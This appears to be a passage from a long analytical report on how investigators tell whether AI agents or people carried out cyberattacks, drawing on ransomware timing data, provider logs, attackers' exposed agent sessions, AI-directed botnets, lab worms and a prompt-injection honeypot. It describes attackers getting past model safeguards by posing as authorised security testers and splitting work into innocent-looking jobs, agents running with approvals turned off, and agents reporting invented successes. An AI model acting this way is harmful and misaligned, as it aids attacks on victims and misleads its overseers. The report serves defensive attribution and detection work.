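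News reports overlooked the gap. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises the finding as a person choosing the objectives and an agent carrying them out and retrying what failed. If a person was pasting commands, the model was only advising them, not acting as an agent.

The difference also affects Bitdefender's forecast, quoted by Coker, that hybrid attacks will increase in 2027 because they make economic sense. If an agent handles its own retries, its operator can attack someone else in the meantime. A person who pastes every command can work faster or attempt harder things, but only against one victim at a time.

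The first retry, in which the attacker repeated the command unchanged, may be the most useful evidence on this point. In an agentic loop, the model has to generate a response even to run the same command again, so a repeat takes about as long as a rewrite. A person with a chatbot can repeat a command with two keystrokes and needs the chatbot only for something new, so their repeats should be much faster than their rewrites. The repeat took 41 seconds and the rewrite 47, which is closer to what an agentic loop would produce.

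This favours the loop only slightly, because it depends on one repeated command. The person may have pasted the error into a chatbot and been told to try again, or may have waited and then retried the command on their own.

In a second investigation, the same pattern of timing led to a different conclusion. Nine days after Baciu's report, Symantec, another security company, published *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*. For about two hours on 23 September, the attackers had submitted long scripts through a web shell, a page on a compromised server that runs an intruder's commands. The scripts were always at least seven seconds apart, and the attackers paused for two to eight minutes before changing strategy. Symantec concluded, with moderate confidence, that a person was copying output into an AI tool and pasting the answers back.

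The 3AM retries were at least 40 seconds apart and new tasks also took minutes, but Bitdefender saw signs of an agentic loop. Judged by speed alone, the school attack would be the more likely example of pasting. The comparison isn't exact, because WMI may have taken longer than the web shell to return results.

Symantec infers that a person was involved because the commands did not arrive in rapid bursts, as they would from a scanner, or at fixed intervals. But an agentic loop wouldn't normally produce either pattern, because it has to wait for each result before it writes the next command. The absence of these patterns is therefore evidence against a fixed script, but not against an agent. Seven seconds is also very little time for a person to copy a result into a chatbot, get an answer and paste it back, unless the chatbot had supplied several scripts at once.

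### How much nine retries can show

Nine retries are a small sample from a nine-day attack. At 40 to 101 seconds each, they total six to fifteen minutes, and anybody could paste commands from a chatbot for that long. By contrast, relaying JADEPUFFER's 600 payloads by hand would have been slow and tedious.

Nine retries are also too few to establish that the size of a change made no difference to the delay. Even if investigators counted the new characters in each retry and found no correlation with the delays, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.66 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that the delay rose in exact proportion to the amount of new text. A fairly strong tendency for larger changes to take longer could therefore go unnoticed. The shortest and longest delays differ by 61 seconds, which is enough variation to hide such a tendency, since typing a 200-character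 command takes about 40 seconds.

Even that calculation is generous because it treats the retries as independent. If they came from one attempt to solve one problem on one network, a slow connection could have delayed them all by a similar amount.

Measuring each delay from the moment the error came back, instead of from the previous command, would therefore help. If the attacker waited 35 seconds for a connection to fail before switching to wmic, the complete rewrite took only 12 seconds, which makes hand typing very unlikely. If the error came back at once, a person had the full 47 seconds, enough to type more than 200 characters. The length of the wmic command also matters, because it determines how long a person would need to type it.

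How strong the evidence from the retries must be depends on the claim. A model's involvement in an attack in September 2026 is unsurprising, because Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them from that same month. Consistent delays between retries and a mistaken call to Veeam are therefore reasonable grounds for classifying the 3AM attack as AI-assisted.

Baciu's description of an agent "working throughout the intrusion" is a much larger claim, and nine retries on 13 September are not enough on their own to support it. More retries would help rule out a person typing the commands, but they might not distinguish an automated loop from a person pasting commands from a chat window, since both can produce delays of similar length. To tell those two apart, investigators would need evidence of something a person pasting commands would struggle to do, such as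 keeping the same pace for many hours without a break.

### Joining the schools' networks

Baciu's clearest example of work that suits a model comes from the last day of the attack. The schools' computers belonged to separate Active Directory domains, each with its own directory of accounts and machines. The affiliate set up trusts between the domains, which let an account from one domain log on to another. A trust works only if every detail is configured correctly on both sides. According to Coker, the affiliate joined three domains and spread a backdoor account's access across them in about three hours.

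After building the trusts, the attacker ran a series of diagnostic checks and restarted the service that maintains the secure connection between domains. Baciu argues that a model suits this kind of repetitive configuration, where each error guides the next attempt, but calls this "interpretation and not a finding". Coker's article repeats the judgement without that caveat.

A person may have done a task even if it suits a model. Network administrators also set up trusts, run diagnostic checks and restart services when something fails. Three hours doesn't seem too fast for a competent person. Delays of similar length between the failed attempts would be better evidence that a model was involved, particularly if some of the corrections were long.

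Whether a human or an AI was doing the work would have made little difference to the schools. Baciu notes that a new trust between domains is rare, so defenders can set an alert for one with little effort. Ladner adds that retries make an attack noisy and easier to detect. An alert for either sign could have given the schools a chance to respond before the affiliate encrypted anything.

### Labelling each phase separately

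Dividing an attack into dated phases would be more useful than giving it a single label such as "hybrid", which doesn't show which parts a model handled. For each phase, investigators would record who or what probably wrote the commands, who chose the steps and how confident they are. In the 3AM case, 13 September would need one entry for the simple commands that came minutes apart, which a person probably chose, and another for the retries. A model probably wrote at least some of the retries, but either a harness or a person could have sent them. The entry for the trusts of 19 September would remain undecided if the task were the only evidence.

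Symantec's report on the retailer shows the advantages of this approach. On 22 September the attackers' commands averaged about 45 characters. They made three typing errors in 110 actions, such as "pwoershell", and corrected them within seconds. They also ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes without changing their method. The next day they submitted around 50 scripts with a median length of more than 500 characters and no typing errors. Some scripts opened with comments that weighed earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. Symantec has high confidence that AI assisted the attackers in this phase, but only moderate confidence that a person was relaying the commands.

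The typed commands provide a baseline from the same intrusion, which is more informative than a general guess about how fast hackers work. The baseline is imperfect, though, because one member of a group may have typed on the first day and another may have used the AI tool on the second.

The attackers also appear to have used AI before the day of hand typing, since similar labelled scripts had already appeared on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September. Comments then disappeared from the records and came back in a different style, which Symantec thinks may mean that the attackers used more than one model. An investigator who identified the model behind one phase could not assume that it was behind the others.

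Investigators need evidence besides speed to label steps as human or AI. If they call every fast stretch AI and every slow stretch human, they will inevitably find that the AI was faster. Symantec largely avoids this problem because it can use typing errors, script length and comments to separate typed commands from AI-written ones. Bitdefender has evidence from the commands that a model took part, but it relies mainly on the delays to separate human steps from AI steps on 13 September.

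Labelling human and AI steps separately can also help to identify the people responsible, because their working hours may still show in when they chose new tasks. In the 3AM case, the commands that came two to sixteen minutes apart would be better evidence of the affiliate's hours. Mixing them with the retries would give the most weight to whatever produced the most commands, which may have been the model.

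## Evidence from AI providers and from attackers' own files

Bitdefender had to infer what a model did in the 3AM attack because it never saw the machines that held the attacker's prompts. In several other cases, investigators have read the prompts, either because they worked for the company that runs the model or because they found files on servers that attackers had accidentally left open to the internet. Prompts settle whether a model took part and often show what its operator wanted. It can still be hard to work out how much of the operation the model ran, because neither the company's records nor the exposed files cover everything an attacker did.

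### What a provider's logs contain

The provider of a hosted model has the prompts, the replies, the account behind them and the time of every request. Its logs also contain whatever else the harness sends, including the output of each command, so the provider can read what the agent obtained from the victim's network.

Logs like these could have settled whether the 3AM attacker was pasting commands from a chatbot. A harness normally returns a command's output in a structured message, while a person using a chat window pastes it in as ordinary text. An instruction that doesn't follow from the previous result probably came from a person, especially if it arrived after a long pause. This sign can be misleading, because some harnesses generate instructions and send them in the same form as a person's.

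### GTG-1002

The best-known case built on a provider's logs is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

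The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers presented the work as defensive security testing. Most of their hacking tools were free and publicly available. People made decisions at certain points:

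| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weaknesses | Whether to start exploiting them |
| Break-in | Wrote, tested and ran the attack code | Whether to use the stolen passwords |
| Spreading through the network | Worked out which passwords opened which systems | Whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
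| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

Anthropic estimated in its announcement of the report that humans made perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign, which fits the five in the table. If each target counted as one campaign, thirty targets would have required at most about 180 decisions, and probably far fewer, since most of the attacks failed before the later stages.

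By Anthropic's own account, people were involved throughout. The company claims that the attack ran "largely" without human intervention, so any retelling that omits "largely" is wrong.

### Estimating a share of the work

Anthropic also estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

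The human share of the work depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, so it could be well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for human effort overall. The share would be smaller still if one counted requests, but close to 100% if one counted only the decisions that committed the group to a risk.

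The 80 to 90% figure is therefore best read as a rough judgement that the model did most of the work. It shouldn't be compared with another company's percentage, because that company may have counted something else.

Anthropic argues that the pace proves Claude was working autonomously, since the operation made several requests a second at its peak. That rate rules out a person typing or pasting each request, but a fixed script could send a model thousands of separate jobs just as fast, without the model choosing what to do next. Anthropic's description of Claude using what it had discovered to decide which services to test is better evidence, and the company could only have got this from the content of the logs.

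Anthropic also reports that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and treats this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for a person. But someone who uploads a large file and asks for a short summary produces the same imbalance.

Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude. Any work they did by hand or with another company's model is missing from the total. The 80 to 90% figure can at most describe the part of the campaign that Anthropic could see, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues repeat it as a share of the whole operation.

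### Checking Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot check most of the claims in Anthropic's report. It names no victims and contains no prompts, log extracts or internet addresses that other companies could look for in their own records. It also gives no evidence for linking the group to the Chinese state.

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for withholding some of this, since victims may not want publicity and the prompts could help other attackers get past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, so some people outside the company have presumably seen more. The company's incentives are also mixed. In the report, it recommends AI for cyber defence, which it sells, but also admits that its product helped a hostile group break into companies and government agencies.

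Even so, a few redacted prompts would have helped. According to the full report, the operators claimed to work for security firms, but according to Anthropic's announcement, they told Claude that it worked for one. The prompts would show which version is right, or whether the attackers used both.

Anthropic's announcement originally put the attack's speed at "thousands of requests per second". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several a second. The correction greatly lowered the measurement that is supposed to rule out a human operator, and outsiders had no logs to check the original figure against.

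Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, links Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* to 37 groups, but not to GTG-1002.

Logs can also be wrong about what happened on the victim's network. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so an investigator who counted its reported successes would have counted too many. The attackers also had to check its results, which is one reason they still needed people.

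### Aur0ra: prompts from a ransomware group

Attackers repeatedly exposed their own files in 2026, providing evidence that does not depend on AI providers' accounts. Aur0ra, also written Aurora, is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that became active that spring. The security company CloudSEK (2026) found an Aur0ra affiliate's home directory on a server that required no password. The directory contained the affiliate's tools, command history, stolen passwords, the encryption program and chat logs from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The affiliate had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July.

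Sophos recovered further Cursor records in late August. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the records show operators giving agents working logins, a route into the network and an objective. The agents then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input. People still carried out the original break-in and deployed the ransomware.

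The operators' prompts show the division of labour between person and agent much more clearly than the delays in the 3AM attack could. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and to try "less noisy" methods. Another asked for the locations of the backup servers. In both cases the operator set a goal or ruled out a method, and the agent had to work out how to proceed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, which covers research by the security company Gambit, describes other prompts that left the agent less choice, because they named the hacking tool to use or told it to follow an existing plan. The operators had generated some of those plans earlier with a model, so even a detailed instruction may have included steps that a model devised.

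Prompts also preserve some of the clues to identity that AI tends to remove, because operators usually write them in their own language. Aur0ra's were in Russian, and Markovic reports that the logs also contained typing errors made on a Cyrillic keyboard, which a model would be unlikely to produce. CloudSEK adds that the affiliate's target lists left out the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics where Russian-speaking criminals have long avoided victims.

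The prompts are good evidence of intent, but investigators can't take them literally, because the operators told the agents that the work was authorised security testing. The stolen files, the encryption program and the ransom negotiations show that the break-ins weren't legitimate, but someone who had only the prompts might think they were. Sophos had seen the same cover story earlier, when attackers used Cursor and Claude to build what they called a testing framework for a red team, a group that attacks a company's systems with its permission.

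Press coverage of Aur0ra mostly acknowledged the human attackers. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, attributes the breaches to the hackers in its headline. The reports differ more on the numbers than on what happened. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) counts targets and Reuters counts confirmed breaches, while CloudSEK's figure of more than twenty covers a longer period and includes attacks that may not have involved Cursor.

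CloudSEK and Gambit also disagree about what the agent did. CloudSEK found the affiliate using Cursor in the final weeks of its records, mainly to plan attacks. Gambit found the agent working inside victims' networks between 8 April and 21 May, according to OODA Loop. Markovic thinks both companies worked from the same open directory. They may have relied on different files, since a history of typed commands wouldn't include everything an agent ran. The two reports therefore give different impressions of how far this affiliate depended on AI.

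### The FortiGate campaign: a person who couldn't adapt

Finding AI on an attacker's server doesn't mean that an agent ran the attack. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker found firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords. They then used the settings stored on the firewalls to enter some of the companies behind them.

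Amazon's researchers found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server, including AI-written attack plans, victims' firewall settings, source code and notes on how the attacks had gone. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one mainly for writing tools and plans and the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave a service the full layout of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked how to get further.

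This is hacking by a person with AI assistance. Amazon found that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan, and couldn't fix attack code that failed or find another way in. They usually moved on to an easier victim. An agentic loop would probably respond to each error with a new attempt, as JADEPUFFER's did, so the lack of such attempts suggests that this attacker was mostly following written instructions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since agents also get stuck.

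Amazon believes the attacker was one person or a very small group with limited skills. Without the server, investigators might have reached a very different conclusion, because hundreds of devices in dozens of countries and a large set of custom tools would normally suggest a skilled team, or perhaps a highly autonomous AI.

AI wrote many of the files, so some details in them are ambiguous. For example, the attack plans cite academic research on AI hacking agents. Amazon takes this as a sign that the attacker follows the field, but a model asked for an attack plan could have added the citations without the attacker knowing about the research.

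### DeepSeek and Hermes Agent: one task, then no recorded input

In a case that Unit 42 published in July 2026, an AI agent exposed the attacker's files. A Chinese-speaking hacker was running Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and controlled it through Telegram. In response to one of the hacker's messages, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which put the whole working directory online. Unit 42 could then read the settings, access keys, target lists and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the researchers could see the attackers trying out various attacks.

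One session from 7 May shows an agent choosing its own steps. The hacker gave it a single task at the start, and Unit 42 recovered no later instructions. The agent downloaded attack code for Langflow, the software that JADEPUFFER's operator also exploited, and found 84 servers running it. The attack failed because of how the servers were set up, and the agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort. It compared ten other product families, picked an automation tool called n8n, and looked up how many copies were online. It probed about 40 of the 25,209 copies in China and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack failed on those too, because they required a login at a step where the attack code only worked without one.

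The agent's notes include a reason for each change of plan, so this is much stronger evidence of a model choosing targets than anything Sysdig had for JADEPUFFER. The notes could misstate why the model did something, but they match the searches and attacks that followed. It is less certain that the hacker gave no more instructions, because some could have been lost. Unit 42 credits the agent with doing "hundreds of hours" of analysis in minutes, but this comparison with human work is doubtful because a simple script could check the version numbers of 40 servers about as quickly.

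None of the attacks in these autonomous sessions succeeded. The successful attacks, including data theft from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment, were part of what Unit 42 calls the manual campaigns. So a claim that no person was involved may be true of the agent's search for targets on 7 May, but not of the thefts.

The case also shows how misleading a provider's view can be. An agent could have done nearly all the work recorded in DeepSeek's logs, while the thefts took place elsewhere. Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002 could be badly off if its logs were similarly incomplete, though nothing in its report suggests that they were.

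It is unclear whether the successful attacks were in fact manual. The hacker had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to the folders for developing attacks, but had turned off the storage of its responses. Unit 42 found no Codex chats and could not tell whether the hacker had used it for those attacks. OpenAI had evidence that Unit 42 lacked. It confirmed that, before Unit 42 contacted it, its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the hacker.

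### Counting the prompts

Records from an attacker's server can also give a more direct measure of human involvement than Anthropic's percentage. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs a campaign from a server that Gambit recovered in September. The operator used three open-source harnesses: Strix to look for weaknesses, Cairn to try to exploit them, and Hermes to direct the campaign. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree.

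Sela counted 1,951 prompts that a person had typed into Hermes over 260 sessions, or about seven and a half per session. Most were a few words of Chinese, such as an instruction to read a report on a target's weaknesses and start. Sela describes the harnesses as running almost entirely unattended. That is fair for Cairn, which could work for hours on one objective, but the number of prompts shows that a person was still involved in running Hermes. The operator also used prompts to check that malicious code on a web page wouldn't stand out, and to tell the agent to clear its traces.

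Counting prompts gives each one equal weight, even though an attacker might choose a victim in one prompt and only ask for a progress update in the next. However, anyone who has the files can repeat the count and read the prompts to see which ones mattered.

Sela checked the agents' reports of success against other evidence. The researchers found stolen data on the server and card-stealing code on the victims' websites, which supported many of the agents' claims. When they could not check a claim directly, they accepted it if the logs also contained supporting evidence, such as a successful response from the victim's server. These checks matter because agents can report false successes, as the invented passwords in Anthropic's case show.

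A harness's settings can also show whether a person approved each command, which was unclear in the JADEPUFFER case. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, examined three open directories from July. The operator had run Hermes in "YOLO mode", which turns off its requests for approval before dangerous commands, so nobody had to approve them. A person could still have been watching and ready to interrupt.

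The files also included session cookies for a ministry website, but the site gives cookies to every visitor, so these don't show that the attacker logged in. Hunt.io and Diachenko found scripts for installing a back door but couldn't confirm that one of the installations had worked. An attacker's server shows what somebody prepared and attempted, but confirming what succeeded often requires the victim's records.

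### Gaps in the records

Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Investigators find only the servers that attackers left open, so careful operators are probably missing from this evidence. Hunt.io searched openly accessible servers for the folder where Hermes saves its results and got 575 hits. Many more records may therefore be available, but the hits count files rather than attackers, and some may come from legitimate users because Hermes is a popular general-purpose agent.

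Provider logs, by contrast, do not exist when an attacker runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on private hardware. The harness may still keep logs, but investigators would have to find the machine first. Otherwise they can only infer what happened, including which model the attacker used, from evidence on the victim's side.

Attackers who use hosted models often use several. In the retail campaign, Claude directed the work while models from two Chinese developers searched for weaknesses, and one of those developers' models also carried out the attacks. Aur0ra's operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and later added models from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor itself. Each developer would have seen a different part of the operation.

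Intermediaries may see more of an attacker's activity than any single AI provider does. The retail attacker paid for models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and Aur0ra's requests went through Cursor. Even if an intermediary doesn't store prompts, its billing records could show that one customer was using all of these models at once. But attackers also use intermediaries to hide. The hacker Unit 42 described reached Claude Code and Codex through a proxy service, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have seen only the proxy's account.

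Privacy limits the evidence anyone can share. An attacker's prompts can contain a victim's passwords and stolen customer records, and a suspicious account may belong to a legitimate security tester. The European Union's data protection law requires a legal basis for passing personal data to another company, and contracts with business customers often promise confidentiality. A provider may break the law if it shares too much, but waiting for a court order may delay its response until long after the attack has ended.

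### Proposals for sharing evidence

Companies mostly share such evidence informally. Unit 42 exchanged information with OpenAI and gave its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. CloudSEK worked through national computer emergency teams. These arrangements work when investigators already know whom to ask.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which agent providers would adopt a common format for security alerts so that one company could quickly read and act on another's warning. An international body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, would collect signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and other providers, look for patterns in them and coordinate the response. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, an existing clearing house for information about online scams.

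A narrower proposal is an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Industries such as banking and health care already have such centres, where members exchange warnings about threats. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

The case for a shared body is that no single company can see all of an attack spread over several models and many victims. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that centres organised by industry or country may not cope when agents attack many sectors at once. They also cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could greatly reduce attackers' chances of success. OpenAI had flagged the account before it heard from Unit 42, so earlier sharing might have helped others.

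One objection is that the companies with the most useful logs may not join such a centre. DeepSeek's models appear in both Unit 42's case and the retail campaign, and Moonshot's appear in Aur0ra's attacks. A US centre would probably have little access to Chinese companies' records, and an international one would need those companies to cooperate despite intense rivalry over AI. Neither centre could obtain prompts sent to a model running on an attacker's own hardware.

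A shared pool of prompts and account details would also attract hackers, and a false alarm at one provider could make others suspect an innocent customer. Companies also have reason not to report that their model helped with an attack, because doing so can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit.

Much of the benefit might be possible without pooling the logs. A verified victim could submit a few distinctive commands and the times they ran, and each provider could search its own records for them. Providers would answer only yes or no, and preserve any matching records until a court or the police asked for them. This would have helped Bitdefender, which had the commands from the 3AM attack but no way of knowing which company, if any, had the prompts. The search would miss matches whenever a harness altered the commands before running them, so a "no" from every provider would not prove that the attacker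 had used a local model.

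## Botnets: finding language-model agents among ordinary bots

Most defenders never see an attacker's prompts. They have only network traffic and whatever the malware leaves on infected machines, and in a botnet, software produces nearly all of this evidence. The strongest argument in the JADEPUFFER case, that a person could hardly have kept up the pace, doesn't help here because botnets were already too fast for a person ten years ago. Investigators therefore have to distinguish AI agents from ordinary automated software.

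### How a botnet receives its orders

In the simplest design, each infected device contacts the attacker's command-and-control server every few seconds or minutes, collects any waiting command, runs it and sends back the result. The device opens the connection, which helps the attacker because firewalls block far more incoming connections than outgoing ones. If somebody shuts down the server, the devices get no more orders, so larger botnets have fallbacks. Unit 42 describes a botnet called TuxBot, whose infected devices can also generate a list of domain names to try, pass signed orders to one another, or pick up instructions from chat channels and from DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

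Defenders usually look for a bot's regular check-ins with its command-and-control server. A person browsing the web produces irregular bursts of requests, while a bot may contact the same server at a fixed interval for hours. Connecting straight to a numerical address can also be a sign, because most software looks up a domain name first. Unit 42's *Almost Half of Malware Samples Communicate Direct to IP* draws on 4 million automated malware analyses and finds that 45% of the samples with command-and-control activity made at least one such connection. But these made up only 23% of all command-and-control connection attempts, so a defender who relied on this sign alone would miss most of the traffic. Regular check-ins can also be harmless, since email programs and software updaters contact their servers on a timer. It is more suspicious when several machines contact one unfamiliar server at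 the same interval.

These methods work equally well whether a person, a script or a model chooses the orders, so they can't show which of the three did. The way a botnet spreads can't show this either. TuxBot's devices break into others by trying 1,496 combinations of username and password, which takes only a list and a few lines of code. Standard ways of describing attacks also leave out this distinction. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue has no category for a model that chooses the steps itself.

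### A botnet run through Gemini

The best-documented botnet of 2026 in which a model chose actions consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes 200 session logs that Trend Micro researchers obtained from the botnet's operator, a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro". The logs, which cover 19 March to 21 April, show the operator running the botnet through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and never typing a command into the botnet's own console. For example, the operator would ask in Russian what files were on the doctor's computer, and Gemini would send that machine the right command.

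Gemini most clearly chose its own steps when the operator needed to move to a new server because firewalls had begun to block the old connections. The operator started a session with one instruction, "Study the C2 (command and control) migration". Gemini read a guide, unpacked the software and started the new server, fixing two errors along the way, in six minutes (12:42 to 12:48).

However, when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, Gemini reported that no infected machines had connected. At 15:12 it identified the cause: Cloudflare, whose network relayed the traffic, was splitting it between the old and new servers. Gemini told the operator to shut down the old one, and by 15:22 all the machines had reconnected. The move took two hours and forty minutes, including the break, and needed a person to switch off a server.

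The guide already listed six steps for restoring the botnet, so the repairs are better evidence of Gemini's own choices than the overall plan is. TrendAI also counted 59 times during the move when Gemini suggested an improvement without being asked. TrendAI puts the operator's share of the work at 11%, but it measured this by the amount of text in the logs, so an agent that writes long explanations will appear to do more of the work. The 11% also doesn't quite match TrendAI's statement that Gemini wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, since a split of 89 to 11 is about eight to one.

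A person clearly wanted the botnet and directed it. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the operator posed as an authorised penetration tester, as Aur0ra's operators did. This cover story didn't always work. Gemini refused to write a program that would spread across a network by itself, and the logs show that the operator gave up on such requests when no workaround succeeded.

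Almost none of this would have been visible from the clinic. Each infected computer ran a short script that requested the same web address every five seconds. Defenders could have spotted these regular requests, or noticed that each one carried the computer's name, but a botnet run by hand could look identical. Commands could also wait on the server for up to five seconds before the infected machine collected them, which would hide exactly when they were sent. The server kept its records only in memory, so anyone who seized it and turned it off would have lost them. Without Gemini's session logs or Google's own records, investigators would probably have taken this for an ordinary botnet.

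### Models on the controller and on the victims' machines

In the ToxNetV2 botnet, too, only the attacker's side uses a model. *17 боевых модулей под управлением ИИ. Бот-сеть ToxNetV2 обрела цифровой разум* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an analysis by the security company Joe Security. The controller sends a description of the botnet to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, through an Nvidia service, then searches the reply for lines marked "ACTION:" and turns them into commands. It can handle some routine jobs by itself, but the operator has to approve anything more serious. Cyber Security News likewise stresses that ToxNetV2 is not an autonomous AI worm.

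The approval step shows how the botnet was designed, but not who makes the decisions in practice. An operator might reject half of the model's suggestions or approve the whole queue without reading it. Nobody can tell from the program which of these happens, and an infected device would receive the same kind of command either way.

In the summer of 2026, an attacker looking for unprotected models to use for free sent the full instructions for a more ambitious agent to one of Symantec's honeypots. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) lists about 74 tools, including some for managing botnets, and a limit of 100,000 actions without human approval. That limit is a setting and doesn't show how much the agent did. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the captured history contained three failed attempts to find flaws in a legitimate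 training site, and that nobody has confirmed a break-in at a real target. The instructions are good evidence that somebody wanted an autonomous botnet, but they don't show that one existed.

In the laboratory, a model has also run on the victims' machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that devises a separate attack for each target. It runs an open-weight model on the machines it has taken over. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the results of fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

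This would defeat the usual remedy for a worm, which is to patch the one flaw it uses. But experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a monitored network would probably attract attention. The worm can partly avoid this by using one machine with a powerful graphics processor to run the model for copies of itself on smaller devices. Defenders would then do better to look for a processor that is suddenly busy and for unexplained traffic between it and other machines. The experiments can't show how well that would work, since the researchers made no attempt to hide the worm and used a deliberately vulnerable network.

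Worms like this may soon appear outside laboratories. According to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that such worms were "months away" and described a program that split itself among 15 Android TV boxes. Each box had to supply only a little computing power, so a sudden jump in one device's activity might be hard to spot.

### Palisade's honeypot

In 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began trying to measure how many language-model agents were among ordinary bots. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers set up to attract attackers over SSH, the usual way of controlling a computer remotely. The researchers planted a prompt injection, aimed at any model that read it, in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands.

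In one version, a message said that the server had a secret command, which required the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would run the next command on its list, but an agent might enter "Washington". The server would then prompt it to write a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its operator's instructions. Sysdig's encoded paragraph in the JADEPUFFER case worked the same way.

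A curious person can also answer the question, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. The agents they built with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read the text and type a reply. Speed does nothing to separate agents from scripts, though. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, because a script doesn't have to work out what to do next. The two tests are useful only in combination:

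| | Follows the planted text | Ignores the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Responds quickly | Probably an agent | A script, or an agent that ignored the text |
| Responds slowly | A person, possibly with a chatbot, or a slow agent | A person, a slow agent or a script with built-in delays |

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions, and in eight of them the attacker followed the planted instructions. In one of the eight, the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person who went along with the request.

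A December 2025 copy of the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* shows 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, and ten came from three of those addresses. None of those ten passed the timing test, so a few people trying out the secret command may account for most of the 14.

The rate of detections had therefore stayed at about one in a million, during a year in which AI-run attacks became much more common. This may be partly because a script costs less to run than an agent for guessing SSH passwords. Palisade's tests have probably also become less effective, because AI companies have trained newer models to ignore instructions planted in the material they read, and an agent that ignores them isn't counted. The timing threshold is out of date too. In the login sequence that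 Sysdig published, JADEPUFFER's agent took at least 11 seconds over each step, so it would have looked human by Palisade's standard.

### Eight agents in eight million

When agents are this rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose eight of 8 million interactions come from agents, and a test flags 99% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about eight agent interactions and about 8,000 others, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

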